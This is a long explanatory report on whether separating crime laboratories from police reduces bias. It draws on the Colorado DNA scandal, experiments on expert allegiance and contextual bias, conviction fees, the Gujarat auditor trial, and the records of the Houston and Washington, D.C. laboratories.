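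Woods did not consistently help the prosecution, either. According to *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty to manipulating data* (Gionet and McRae, 2026), she deleted values in more than 30 sexual assault cases and reported that there was no male DNA, when there was some or when possible contamination called for a new test. Such a report is a potential error of impunity, because it can let a rapist go free. In two homicide cases, prosecutors accepted lighter sentences because they feared that Woods's involvement would lead to an acquittal. But Michael Clark left prison in 2025 after 12 years, when a judge overturned his murder conviction in a case where Woods had handled DNA evidence. Prosecutors said they would retry Clark, and the district attorney said the DNA was not the only problem with the case.

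Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to perjury, forgery, cybercrime and attempting to influence a public servant. On 8 September a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026), which puts the possible cost to the state at more than $11 million. That same week, the bureau's director acknowledged that the bureau had missed the signs for years and said it had made changes (Vaccarelli, *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs*, 2026).

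The count of affected cases has risen from 652 in January 2024 to at least 1,045, about a tenth of all the cases Woods worked on. The count may never be complete, because some of the original instrument data no longer exists. In November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Exoneration Project asked the Colorado Supreme Court to shift the burden of proof to the state, which would have to show that Woods had not tampered with a defendant's evidence. They call the bureau's silence after 2014 and 2018 a cover-up, according to The Denver Focal's *ACLU Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado DNA Scandal, Alleges Years-Long Cover-Up* (2026). The bureau replied that the courts should deal with each case individually.

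Colorado has passed a law requiring the authorities to notify people whose evidence may be affected, and defence lawyers say they now have more cases than they can handle, according to a Colorado Public Radio report quoted in *The very messy Missy Woods 'scandal'* (2026). The state also chose to set up an oversight board run through the attorney general's office, according to KUNC's *Colorado forensics unit needs more staff and more independence audit says* (2025). The laboratory appears to have stayed within the bureau, since the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Forensic Services Section DNA Evidence Testing*, released in February 2026, still treats it as a section of the bureau.

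### Sorting the causes

Separation is best suited to removing direct pressure from police or prosecutors to reach a particular result, but this is also the cause with the least evidence. The closest examples are the Houston drug case and the reporting guidance in North Carolina, and neither involved a known order from a detective or prosecutor. Part of the reason may be that analysts who know what their employer hopes for do not need to be told, so an inquiry that looks for instructions will not find any.

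Withheld results are easier to document, because reviewers can compare a laboratory's notes with its report. Laboratories in Houston and North Carolina both withheld results, and both belonged to investigators. Separation weakens the motive to withhold results, but it does not give the defence access to the notes.

Dookhan, who worked under a health department, and Woods, who worked under a detective agency, both fabricated or altered data to raise their output. Their managers rewarded speed and did not ask how one person could do so much more than everyone else. A separate laboratory also has backlogs, and police and prosecutors still want its results quickly. Falsification happens at private companies too. Giannelli notes that Orchid Cellmark, then the world's largest private DNA testing firm, dismissed an analyst in 2004 for falsifying test data.

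Misconduct lasted so long in Houston, Massachusetts and Colorado because supervision was weak. Separation can help if the police are underfunding the laboratory or blocking discipline, as they were in Houston. Elsewhere, the laboratory's own supervisors failed. A simple comparison of Woods's worksheet with the instrument's data caught her in 2018. That check would work under any management, but someone needed to repeat it across her other cases.

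The FBI's problems with hair analysis stemmed from unvalidated methods, which examiners can take with them to a new agency.

| Case | Controlling body | Main cause | Would separation address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | City police department | Neglect and weak supervision; some withheld and invented results | Partly. The director could discipline staff and argue for money, but might still lack funds |
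| North Carolina | State Bureau of Investigation, under the attorney general | Reports that left out negative or inconclusive blood tests | Probably in large part, though giving the defence the full notes is a more direct remedy |
| FBI hair testimony | FBI | Exaggerated claims from an unvalidated method | Very little without research and limits on testimony |
| Massachusetts | Department of Public Health until July 2012, then State Police | Dookhan: fabrication to raise output. Farak: drug use at work. Both: weak supervision | No. The laboratories were already separate for most of the period |
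| Colorado | Colorado Bureau of Investigation | Altered data to work faster; managers who mishandled warnings | Very little. The laboratory's own managers returned Woods to casework |

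## Do experts lean towards whoever employs or pays them?

Official inquiries can establish that a police laboratory issued slanted reports, but not that its connection to the police caused the slant, because nobody can send the same cases through the same laboratory under a different employer. Experimenters can get closer to identifying the cause by giving similar experts the same evidence, varying the client, the background information or the source of the fee, and comparing the findings.

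Neal and Grisso (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Bias in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, define bias as any systematic influence on a judgement other than the truth, which excludes random errors. They think colleagues and lawyers soon recognize the "hired guns" who deliberately put a "spin" on their reports, and they worry more about experts who are biased without realizing it.

### Working for one side

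Adversarial allegiance is an expert's tendency to reach findings that favour the side that hired them. It is difficult to detect in real cases because lawyers look for experts whose views suit their case. In American proceedings to confine sex offenders after their prison sentences, the state's experts reported much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's experts. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) set out to explain this gap in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* The experts may have leaned towards their clients, but the same gap would appear if prosecutors hired harsh scorers and defence lawyers hired lenient ones.

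In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which lawyers did not choose the experts. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two common tools for assessing offenders, in return for some paid work later. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 came back three weeks later to score case files at $100 each. The participants thought they were consulting on a large batch of real cases. The researchers had randomly assigned them to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence, and everyone scored the same files from old cases, with the names removed.

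Each expert first spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who was part of the deception. The lawyer's remarks were slanted but realistic. In the "defence" version, for example, the lawyer pointed out that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. The lawyer also hinted at more paid work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was *d* = 0.85. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

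*d* = (average prosecution score − average defence score) / standard deviation

Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means the average prosecution expert scored higher than about 80% of the defence experts. The two groups still overlap a good deal, and 0.85 was the top of the range.

The gap depended on the tool. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has a maximum score of 40 and requires judgements of character, such as whether the offender is "glib" or superficially charming. On the three main cases, prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, which ordinary scoring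 error should produce less than 3% of the time. A six-point difference can matter a great deal because a score of 30 or more usually marks an offender as dangerous.

The Static-99R relies on recorded facts such as age and past offences, so it leaves less to the scorer's judgment than the PCL-R does. The difference between the sides was smaller on the Static-99R, and it reached statistical significance in only one of the four cases, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog post about the experiment. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* likewise attributes the PCL-R's larger gap to its reliance on clinical inference.

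Evaluators still have to report a mechanical score. In 2014 Caroline Chevalier, Boccaccini, Murrie and Jorge Varela examined how evaluators in real cases presented Static-99R results. They found signs of allegiance in the reporting and interpretation, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Because lawyers choose their experts in real cases, this is weaker evidence than the experiment. But it suggests that a fixed scoring rule may move the bias from scoring to how evaluators report and interpret the scores.

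The experiment had no neutral group working for a court, so it can't show whether the prosecution experts scored too high, the defence experts too low, or both. The experts worked from paper files and never faced cross-examination. Murrie acknowledged in the association's press release, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that some of them showed no bias. Predicting whether someone will reoffend involves far more judgement than identifying cocaine, so the size of the effect may be a poor guide to bias among drug chemists.

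It is also hard to say why the two groups differed. Both earned the same fee, so the amount of money cannot explain it. But loyalty to the client, hope of the future work hinted at, and the point of view in the lawyer's pep talk could all have contributed.

The scores did not vary with experience, specialty or attitude to sex offenders. When the researchers later sent participants their results, most blamed the bias on other experts. Experts in public jobs suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected veterans. If these reactions are typical, an expert's sincere assurance of being objective is very weak evidence of objectivity.

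Repeating the experiment would be hard because forensic psychologists now know about the deception. "We're pretty sure they'll never believe us again," Boccaccini told Pacific Standard.

Experts can also have an allegiance to a product. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compares studies of the Static-99 and two other risk tools according to who carried them out. The correlation between a tool's scores and later offending was 0.37 in studies by the tool's designers and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The difference remained after the researchers excluded the studies that first introduced the tools. One possible innocent explanation is that designers use their own tools more carefully. Still, of all this evidence, this comparison is the closest to an AI developer testing its own model.

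### What the examiner already knows

Contextual bias occurs when information irrelevant to a test, such as news that a suspect has confessed, influences an expert's judgement. Even an examiner with no loyalty to either side and no preference about the result may see a match more readily after hearing about a confession.

The best-known experiment used a real mistake by the FBI, which in 2004 wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *A Biased Opinion*, a study of bias in fingerprint work, recounts that the FBI had to admit its error after Spanish police arrested another man whose print was a better match. In the experiment, Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in past casework, but said it was the pair the FBI had got wrong.

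The researchers told the examiners to ignore the story and judge only the prints. According to The Psychologist, one again declared a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The result is striking, but it comes from five people and an extreme story. The examiners also never re-examined another old pair without a story, so the experiment can't show how often they would have changed their minds anyway.

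Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist, and David Charlton, a fingerprint examiner, addressed some of this in a second experiment, also published in 2006. They gave six examiners eight pairs of prints each, again from the examiners' own old cases. The examiners had originally judged half of the pairs to be matches and half to be exclusions, meaning that the prints came from different people. Four pairs came with no information about the case. The other four came with a remark an examiner might hear in routine work, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

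The examiners changed their decisions in six of the 48 comparisons, four of the 24 with a story and two of the 24 without. Only two examiners were consistent throughout, and one made three of the six changes. These numbers are too small to prove contextual bias, although textbooks and reports often cite the experiment as proof of it. If the stories had no effect and each comparison were independent, six changes would still split at least this unevenly about two times in three.

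All four changes that followed a story were away from a match, three to an exclusion and one to "cannot decide". None of the 12 suggestions that the suspect was guilty led an examiner to change an exclusion to a match. The only examiner who made that change had heard no story. The experiment therefore gives little support to the fear that incriminating news leads examiners in police laboratories to implicate innocent people. It does show that experienced examiners sometimes reach different conclusions about the same prints, especially difficult ones, when they examine them again.

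Later work on fingerprints supports the same conclusion. In one experiment on verification, in which a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion, suggestive context made specialists more reluctant to declare a match. They made 4 errors, while laypeople given the same task made 46. Context still influences experts, but training seems to make them more cautious and less credulous than novices. However, a cautious examiner may miss a true match and let a guilty person go.

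Even material an examiner needs can influence their judgment. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether crime-scene prints were good enough to use. Examiners were more likely to say yes when they saw a print beside a non-matching comparison print than when they saw it alone, even if the crime-scene print was very poor.

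*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) tested the belief that DNA analysis is less open to bias than other forensic methods, using evidence from a gang rape in Georgia. One attacker had accepted a plea bargain and named other men, who denied taking part. Under state law, the prosecution needed corroboration of the attacker's account. The original analysts, who knew about the case, reported that they could not exclude one of the named men as a contributor to a mixture of several people's DNA.

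Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory without telling them about the plea bargain. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

The 17 analysts worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, yet they reached three different conclusions from identical data. The evidence for contextual bias is much weaker, because Dror and Hampikian compared the 17 with the analysts who had handled the real case and did not choose at random who heard about the plea bargain. The original analysts may have differed in training or laboratory practice, or they may have been among the minority who would have reached that answer anyway. Telling half of the 17 about the plea bargain would have been a better test, although the researchers point out that people react less to a story invented for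 an experiment than to one they believe. They concede that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework.

Other researchers have confirmed that analysts disagree about DNA mixtures. John Butler of NIST sent identical data to many laboratories and asked how rare the matching profile was. The answers ranged from about 1 in 435,000 to about 1 in a quadrillion, according to Dror and Hampikian. A later federally funded study found variation between laboratories and between examiners in the same laboratory. Most laboratories could interpret a mixture of two people's DNA reasonably well, but a mixture of three was beyond most of them, Criminal Legal News' *Three's a Crowd* reports. This variation can occur without bias, but where competent analysts can reach several answers, a hint from a detective may determine which one they choose.

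### Fees on conviction

The cruder worry is that public laboratories may benefit financially from convictions. In some states, courts order defendants to pay a fee for the laboratory work in their case only if they are convicted, and the money goes to the laboratory or to a state fund that supports it.

The economist Roger Koppl and the criminologist Meghan Sacks drew attention to these fees in 2013, in *The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions*, as an example of what economists call a multitask problem. The public wants its police, prosecutors and forensic scientists to obtain convictions and to make sure they have the right person. Convictions are easy to count and reward, but accuracy isn't, because nobody knows for certain which of the convicted are innocent. If pay or funding depends on convictions, accuracy may suffer.

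According to *Due Process and Ethics* (Behan and Sapir, 2019), 17 states, including California, Florida, Illinois, New Jersey and Virginia, have laws that give crime laboratories a fee when a defendant is convicted. Tennessee collected more than $22 million over 11 years from drunk-driving convictions alone. Behan and Sapir are lawyers who want states to abolish the fees. Professional rules forbid lawyers to pay a witness according to the outcome of a case, and they argue that a conviction fee gives the laboratory's staff a similar interest. In their view, passing the money through a general fund first does not solve the problem, because the laboratory still receives it.

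Tennessee's highest court upheld that state's arrangement in *State v. Decosimo* in 2018. As of 2019, no other state's courts had ruled on the practice. The count of 17 states also dates from 2019 and seems to be the latest, so some of them may have changed their laws since.

The fees create an incentive, but neither Koppl and Sacks nor Behan and Sapir measured whether analysts in states with conviction fees report more positive results than analysts elsewhere. There are reasons to expect a small effect. An analyst on a fixed salary gains nothing directly from one conviction, and measuring blood alcohol with an instrument leaves less room for wishful thinking than interpreting a smudged fingerprint. But a director who depends on the fees could still influence analysts through hiring, promotions and priorities. A researcher could compare a laboratory's results before and after its state introduced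 or abolished a fee, but would have to allow for changes in what the police chose to submit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects an inspector's findings comes from an experiment outside forensic science. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state's High Court had required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

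The court had foreseen a conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

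The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for two years. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
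- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been close to the engineers' results.

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

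False reports of compliance were about 80% less common in the group with the new rules. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, however. For soot and dust, 39% of the auditors' readings in the reformed group still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

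The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old system. This is the same kind of unit as Murrie's *d*, and by that measure the drop is small. It came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the drop in average pollution, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

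Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of their changes produced the effect, since every plant in the reformed group received all of them. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. Without the surprise checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business even with the checks in place.

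Two comparisons give some clues about the effects of the reform's separate parts. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no such jump in the other group. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was part of the random assignment, so both are only suggestive.

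The trial is much stronger evidence than the fingerprint and DNA experiments. It was large and randomized, it took place in a working market, and the researchers could check the auditors' readings against independent measurements. But it mostly measured fraud. An auditor who invents a reading knows it, whereas Murrie's experts seem to have believed in their scores. Remedies for dishonest auditors may do less for honest ones who lean towards whoever pays them. Gujarat's regulator also had real power, and had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might have changed little if nobody had acted on them.

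### What separation can change

These experiments involve three sources of bias: loyalty to a side, irrelevant knowledge of the case, and money. Administrative separation affects each differently.

Separating a laboratory from the police most directly affects its funding, since the police no longer set its budget. But conviction fees come from state law, and a legislature could keep sending them to a laboratory that had left the police department. Separate management may also achieve little by itself. Gujarat's auditors worked for their own firms, and no factory manager could promote or discipline them, but they still filed false reports in a system where the factory chose and paid the auditor.

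Separation probably weakens allegiance without removing it. An analyst in a police department has colleagues, a career and perhaps a pension on one side of the case, and a new employer would loosen those ties. But Murrie's experts showed allegiance even though they had never been on either side's staff and had met one lawyer for only fifteen minutes. Analysts in a separate laboratory that takes nearly all its requests from police and prosecutors would deal with one side for much longer. No experiment has compared a brief engagement with years of employment, so it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that cutting the employment tie would help.

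Contextual bias doesn't depend on who runs the laboratory, because a detective can mention a confession to any analyst. The remedy is to withhold or delay that information. For DNA, *Sequential Unmasking* proposed that analysts interpret the crime-scene sample before seeing the suspect's profile. A police laboratory could adopt that rule and remain part of the police department.

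## How have the separated laboratories in Houston and Washington, D.C. fared?

Houston and Washington, D.C. both moved forensic work out of their police departments after the 2009 report. Houston's laboratory has long delays and has disclosed mistakes, but it remains accredited and many reformers admire it. Washington's laboratory had to stop DNA testing in 2015 and lost its forensic accreditation in 2021. Both were separate from the police, so something else must explain the difference.

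### How Houston set up its laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center is a local government corporation, a legal form that lets a Texas city create a separate company for a public purpose. The city council approved it in June 2012. The mayor appoints its directors with the council's approval, and most of its money comes from an agreement under which the city approves its budget each year, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditors' Report* (2025).

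In *The Secret Life of Crime Labs* (Stout, 2023), Peter Stout, the Center's president, credits senior police officials with the idea of moving the laboratory out of the police department, as the 2009 report had recommended. They reached that conclusion after spending a decade repairing the old laboratory bit by bit. The Center's nine directors are unpaid. Directors over the years have included retired judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, scientists, retired police officers and three people who had gone to prison for crimes they did not commit. One of the three, Anna Vasquez, was still a director in 2026. Stout says he regularly annoys the police chief, the district attorney and the mayor, but works for none of them.

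That independence was tested in 2023, when the district attorney called the laboratory's delays "unacceptable", according to KPRC 2's *Testing facing longer delays at Houston Forensic Science Center, even after millions* (2023). The police union demanded Stout's resignation, according to Houston Landing's *Houston police union calls for forensic crime lab president to resign*. Neither could dismiss him, and he was still president in July 2026, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2026). The head of a police laboratory would have had much less protection. The laboratory is less independent of the mayor, who appoints the board and has a large say in the budget.

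The first board spent two years drafting documents and negotiating over which police units would move. The Center took over on 3 April 2014, with 85 city employees and 48 police officers who had worked in the old laboratory. It had to set up its own payroll, purchasing, computer systems and laboratory procedures, and arrange for bottled water because the building's pipes contained lead. By March 2023 it had about 212 staff, and only three were still city employees. Stout says hiring and buying equipment are now far easier than in most government bodies, but he thinks people who discuss independence overlook how much administration it takes.

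The police kept control of evidence storage for another decade. In April 2024 the city told the Center to begin taking it over. Stout and Castillo (2026) told a city council committee that the Center would receive and preserve evidence, while the police would still decide when to dispose of it. The Center finished building its new storage in 2025 and planned to move the sexual assault kits and frozen samples next. It also has its own crime scene investigators, so in many homicides it both collects and tests the evidence.

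Police officers nevertheless submit the overwhelming majority of the Center's work. An office within the Center handles their requests, partly to keep irrelevant information away from analysts, but Stout calls it "a very porous filter".

Anyone can watch the Houston Forensic Science Center's board meetings online and read the papers. *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), the packet for the May meeting, includes figures on rejected evidence, testimony, and the blind proficiency tests that the Center slips into ordinary casework. Experienced colleagues had watched 85% of its staff's court appearances between January and April.

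### Turnaround and backlogs

Newspapers have reported that average turnaround fell from 145 days under the police to 45 days under the Houston Forensic Science Center. The 45-day figure doesn't describe the laboratory today. In July 2026 the Center's website listed typical times for nine kinds of request, and only three were below 45 days: drug cases with the defendant in jail (29 days), blood alcohol tests (34) and unlocked phones in homicide cases (7). Marijuana cases took 281 days. The newspaper figure may have been right for an earlier year, but an average also depends heavily on the mix of work. A laboratory that does many quick blood alcohol tests can have a low average while its firearms cases wait for months.

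The Houston Forensic Science Center counts a request as backlogged once it is more than 30 days old. The figures in Forensic's *DA Says City Can't Prioritize Murder Cases Because of Crime Lab Backlog* add up to more than 3,900 backlogged requests in 2023. About 1,560 were drug cases, and nearly 1,200 were sexual assault kits or other DNA work.

The Houston Forensic Science Center's *January 9, 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that during 2025 the DNA backlog, excluding sexual assault kits, fell by 73% and the backlog of drugs other than marijuana fell by 42%. Only 30 sexual assault kits had waited longer than 90 days. The firearms backlog grew, however. A new firearms examiner needs two years of training, and Texas has only 72 licensed ones. The minutes report no fingerprint backlog, but by July 2026 a typical fingerprint comparison took 63 days, so either the work had slowed or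 the minutes understated the backlog.

The surrounding county's own laboratory is much faster than Houston's on most of the work that both do. The table compares Houston's typical times with those in the Harris County Institute of Forensic Sciences' *Notable Crime Laboratory Metrics* (2026).

| Type of request | Houston, July 2026 | Harris County, January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, defendant in jail | 29 days | 12 days |
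| Blood alcohol | 34 days | 16 days |
| Alcohol and other drugs in blood | 242 days | 47 days |
| DNA in sexual assault cases | 81 days | 75 days |
| Firearms comparison | 140 days | 37 days |

The comparison is a little unfair to Houston. Its figures leave out urgent cases and those with a court date, which probably move faster, while the county reports an average. The county laboratory also handles fewer cases and offers fewer kinds of test, according to Houston Landing's *Houston forensic crime lab not alone in facing extensive evidence backlog*. But the gaps in toxicology and firearms are too large for differences in definition alone to explain. They don't support police control either, because the county laboratory belongs to the same institute as the medical examiner and doesn't answer to the sheriff.

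### Money

In the year to June 2025, the city provided $32.1 million, or about 90%, of the Center's $35.7 million revenue. Federal grants brought in $3 million, down from $5.8 million the year before, and the Center spent $2.2 million more than it received.

The Houston laboratory has asked for emergency help before. In 2016, after requests for its services rose, it asked the mayor for more money for the second time that year, this time an extra $2.5 million, and warned of layoffs within weeks, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Success pushes Houston crime lab into financial crisis*. The laboratory now competes for funds at city hall instead of inside the police department.

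For the year that began in July 2026, the board requested $38.8 million from the city, an 11% increase. Stout defended the request by comparing costs per case. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *March 13, 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) put spending at about $1,600 for each of 22,000 requests, against $2,200 for a laboratory with Houston's mix of work. The $2,200 figure is Stout and Castillo's estimate of what Houston ought to spend. The presentation to the council committee shows that they based it on the 75th percentile of other laboratories' costs because they think most laboratories spend too little, so a typical laboratory with the same work would spend less than $2,200.

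The city agreed to a 7% increase, which left the Center about $1.5 million short, according to GatherGov's *Houston, Texas Development News* (2026), an automated summary of public meetings. The source is weak, but its figures are consistent, since adding 7% to the previous $34.9 million gives about $37.3 million. The board discussed cutting overtime, training and travel. Stout and Castillo had warned in April that a smaller increase would lengthen backlogs and end the transfer of the evidence store.

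### Errors that Houston disclosed

Texas law requires laboratories to report serious errors to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state oversight body. In April 2017 the Houston Forensic Science Center (2017) reported one of its crime scene investigators. An audit had found incomplete records in 65 cases, including 26 homicides and five shootings by police officers, and misplaced evidence in eight. The Center had to amend all 65 reports. A county prosecutor was the first to question the investigator's work, on two of the police shootings, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Center had already investigated the same person once, provided more training and allowed a return to work, much as Colorado's managers did with Missy Woods.

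The Houston Forensic Science Center then dismissed two employees in 2018. One, a digital evidence analyst, had shredded original notes from a homicide scene, and a colleague told a supervisor (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2018). In October, the center dismissed another crime scene investigator for breaking its rules while examining evidence in two sexual assault cases (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2018).

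A larger case became public in 2024. The district attorney's office sent 392 notices telling defendants that information about a dismissed analyst might help them, according to KPRC 2's *Murder of Migos rapper Takeoff at Houston bowling alley among nearly 400* (2024). ABC13 reported that more than 550 cases might be affected. The Center said it had dismissed the analyst partly for mishandling a proficiency test, which involved no real evidence. The notices show that one employee's work can affect many cases, but they do not mean that anyone found errors in hundreds of them.

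In 2025 staff reported 194 departures from procedure. The Center's quality director told the board that this was healthy because it suggests employees are willing to admit them. That is plausible, but sloppy work would also produce a high number.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice*, the introduction to a 2023 collection of scholarly articles, calls the Center an exemplar of forensic science, but Stout wrote the collection's opening article, so the praise comes from a friendly source. On the published record, Houston's laboratory is open, but it is often slow and sometimes makes errors. It is still much better than the police laboratory it replaced, though some of the improvement came before the separation, when the police department replaced the managers and DNA staff.

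### Washington's Department of Forensic Sciences

The District of Columbia passed a law creating the Department of Forensic Sciences in 2011, and the department opened in October 2012. It took over the police laboratory's work and the city's public health laboratory. Unlike Houston's corporation, it is a city department, and the mayor chooses its director. A board of outside scientists advises the department and can review complaints but does not manage it.

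Federal prosecutors from the US Attorney's Office handle most serious crimes by adults in Washington. They rely on the laboratory's findings but have no authority over its staff or budget, and the city has no authority over the prosecutors. This arrangement mattered because federal prosecutors set off both of the laboratory's crises.

The first concerned DNA mixtures, on which even competent laboratories often disagree. Early in 2015 the prosecutors stopped sending DNA evidence to the department and asked outside experts to review its cases. The experts objected to how its analysts interpreted mixtures and calculated the odds. The mayor ordered an audit, and in April the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) told the department to suspend DNA casework after its auditors found the procedures inadequate and doubted the analysts' competence. Max Houck, the department's first director and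 one of the FBI scientists behind the 2002 study of hair comparison, resigned within days. DNA testing resumed in early 2016 under a new director, Jenifer Smith.

The second crisis began with two killings in 2015. The department's firearms examiners reported that the same gun had fired cartridge cases found at both scenes. Prosecutors preparing for trial asked outside examiners to recheck the evidence, and those examiners concluded that the cartridge cases came from different guns. The department changed its finding to "inconclusive". Prosecutors then accused its managers of hiding that members of their own staff had also rejected the match.

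ANAB suspended the department's accreditation for all forensic testing on 2 April 2021. SNA's *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report*, by consultants who later assessed the laboratory, says ANAB cited the apparent firearms errors and the managers' alleged failure to disclose information, both of which the US Attorney's Office had reported. Auditors disagreed with the department's firearms examiners in a number of cases, not only about one pair of killings, according to WTOP's *Bowser has confidence in DC's reaccredited crime lab* (2023). Smith resigned in May 2021, and the department lost its accreditation.

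Prosecutors exposed the false link between the two killings, even though it had helped the prosecution. They had reason to, because a prosecutor who presents a bad match may convict the wrong person, or lose the case if the defence finds the error first. The US Attorney's Office could also afford its own experts, which few defendants can. Separation made it easier for the office to go public, since it was accusing another agency rather than its own colleagues. But the events of 2015 also show how much a separate laboratory depends on its main user. Although the prosecutors had no power over the department's budget, they could still take away much of its DNA work.

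### The slow return of accreditation

After the suspension, the city sent evidence to federal and private laboratories, according to DCist's *DC crime lab regains partial accreditation*. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives did the ballistics tests. The department took more than two years to apply for re-accreditation, and applied for only two of its five units, biology and chemistry. Councilmember Brianne Nadeau's *Councilmember shares crime lab reaccreditation update* calls the progress "glacial".

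ANAB approved those two units in December 2023, and its *Certificate of Accreditation* (ANAB, 2023) runs until April 2028. Two months after the approval, the laboratory had an interim director and a large backlog, and former members of its scientific advisory panel were in a public dispute with its leaders over transparency. The dispute led to ethics complaints and a referral to the city's inspector general, according to WTOP's *Cleared to process some evidence again, DC crime lab faces big backlog* (2024).

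The fingerprint unit regained its accreditation in January 2025. The DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *FY 2025 Performance Accountability Report* (2026) lists this among the year's three accomplishments. Fox 5 DC's *DC's crime lab regains accreditations* reported that the department was "fully accredited again", but the DC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Bowser Announces Reaccreditation of DC Department of Forensic Sciences Latent Fingerprint* (2025) names only fingerprints, biology and chemistry. The firearms unit, where the second crisis began, does not appear to have regained its accreditation.

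Fox 5 DC attributes the collapse to weak legislation, a lack of resources and the prosecutors' decision to act outside the oversight system the law had set up. The criticism of prosecutors has some merit, because they could have taken their doubts to the scientific board and perhaps had them settled with less damage. But it is a criticism of how they raised their doubts, and it does not make the firearms findings any better.

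### Why did the two laboratories turn out differently?

The two laboratories are similarly independent on paper. They differ most clearly in who manages them and what happens to bad news.

| Kind of independence | Houston | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A board appoints the president; the mayor and council appoint the board | The mayor appoints the director; a scientific board only advises |
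| Budget | The city provides about 90% and must approve the total | The city funds the department |
| Choice of examiner | Police send most requests to the Center, which hires outside laboratories for some of them | Prosecutors turned to outside experts in both crises; other laboratories took over after 2021 |
| Access to material | The Center investigates crime scenes and is taking over the evidence store; police decide on disposal | The department depends on evidence and requests from police and prosecutors |
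| Staff ties | Began with police and city staff, nearly all since replaced | Took over police work; its first two directors had both worked for the FBI |
| Control over publication | Open board meetings and public notices of errors; state law requires disclosure | Prosecutors accused managers of concealing errors; former advisers later complained about transparency |

Houston's board probably helped, because it gives the president some distance from the mayor and has to discuss the laboratory's problems in public. But there is little sign that the directors themselves caught mistakes. In the cases Houston disclosed, the first warning came from a prosecutor, a colleague or the Center's own checks. Washington's board had more scientific expertise and could look into complaints, but it didn't prevent either crisis.

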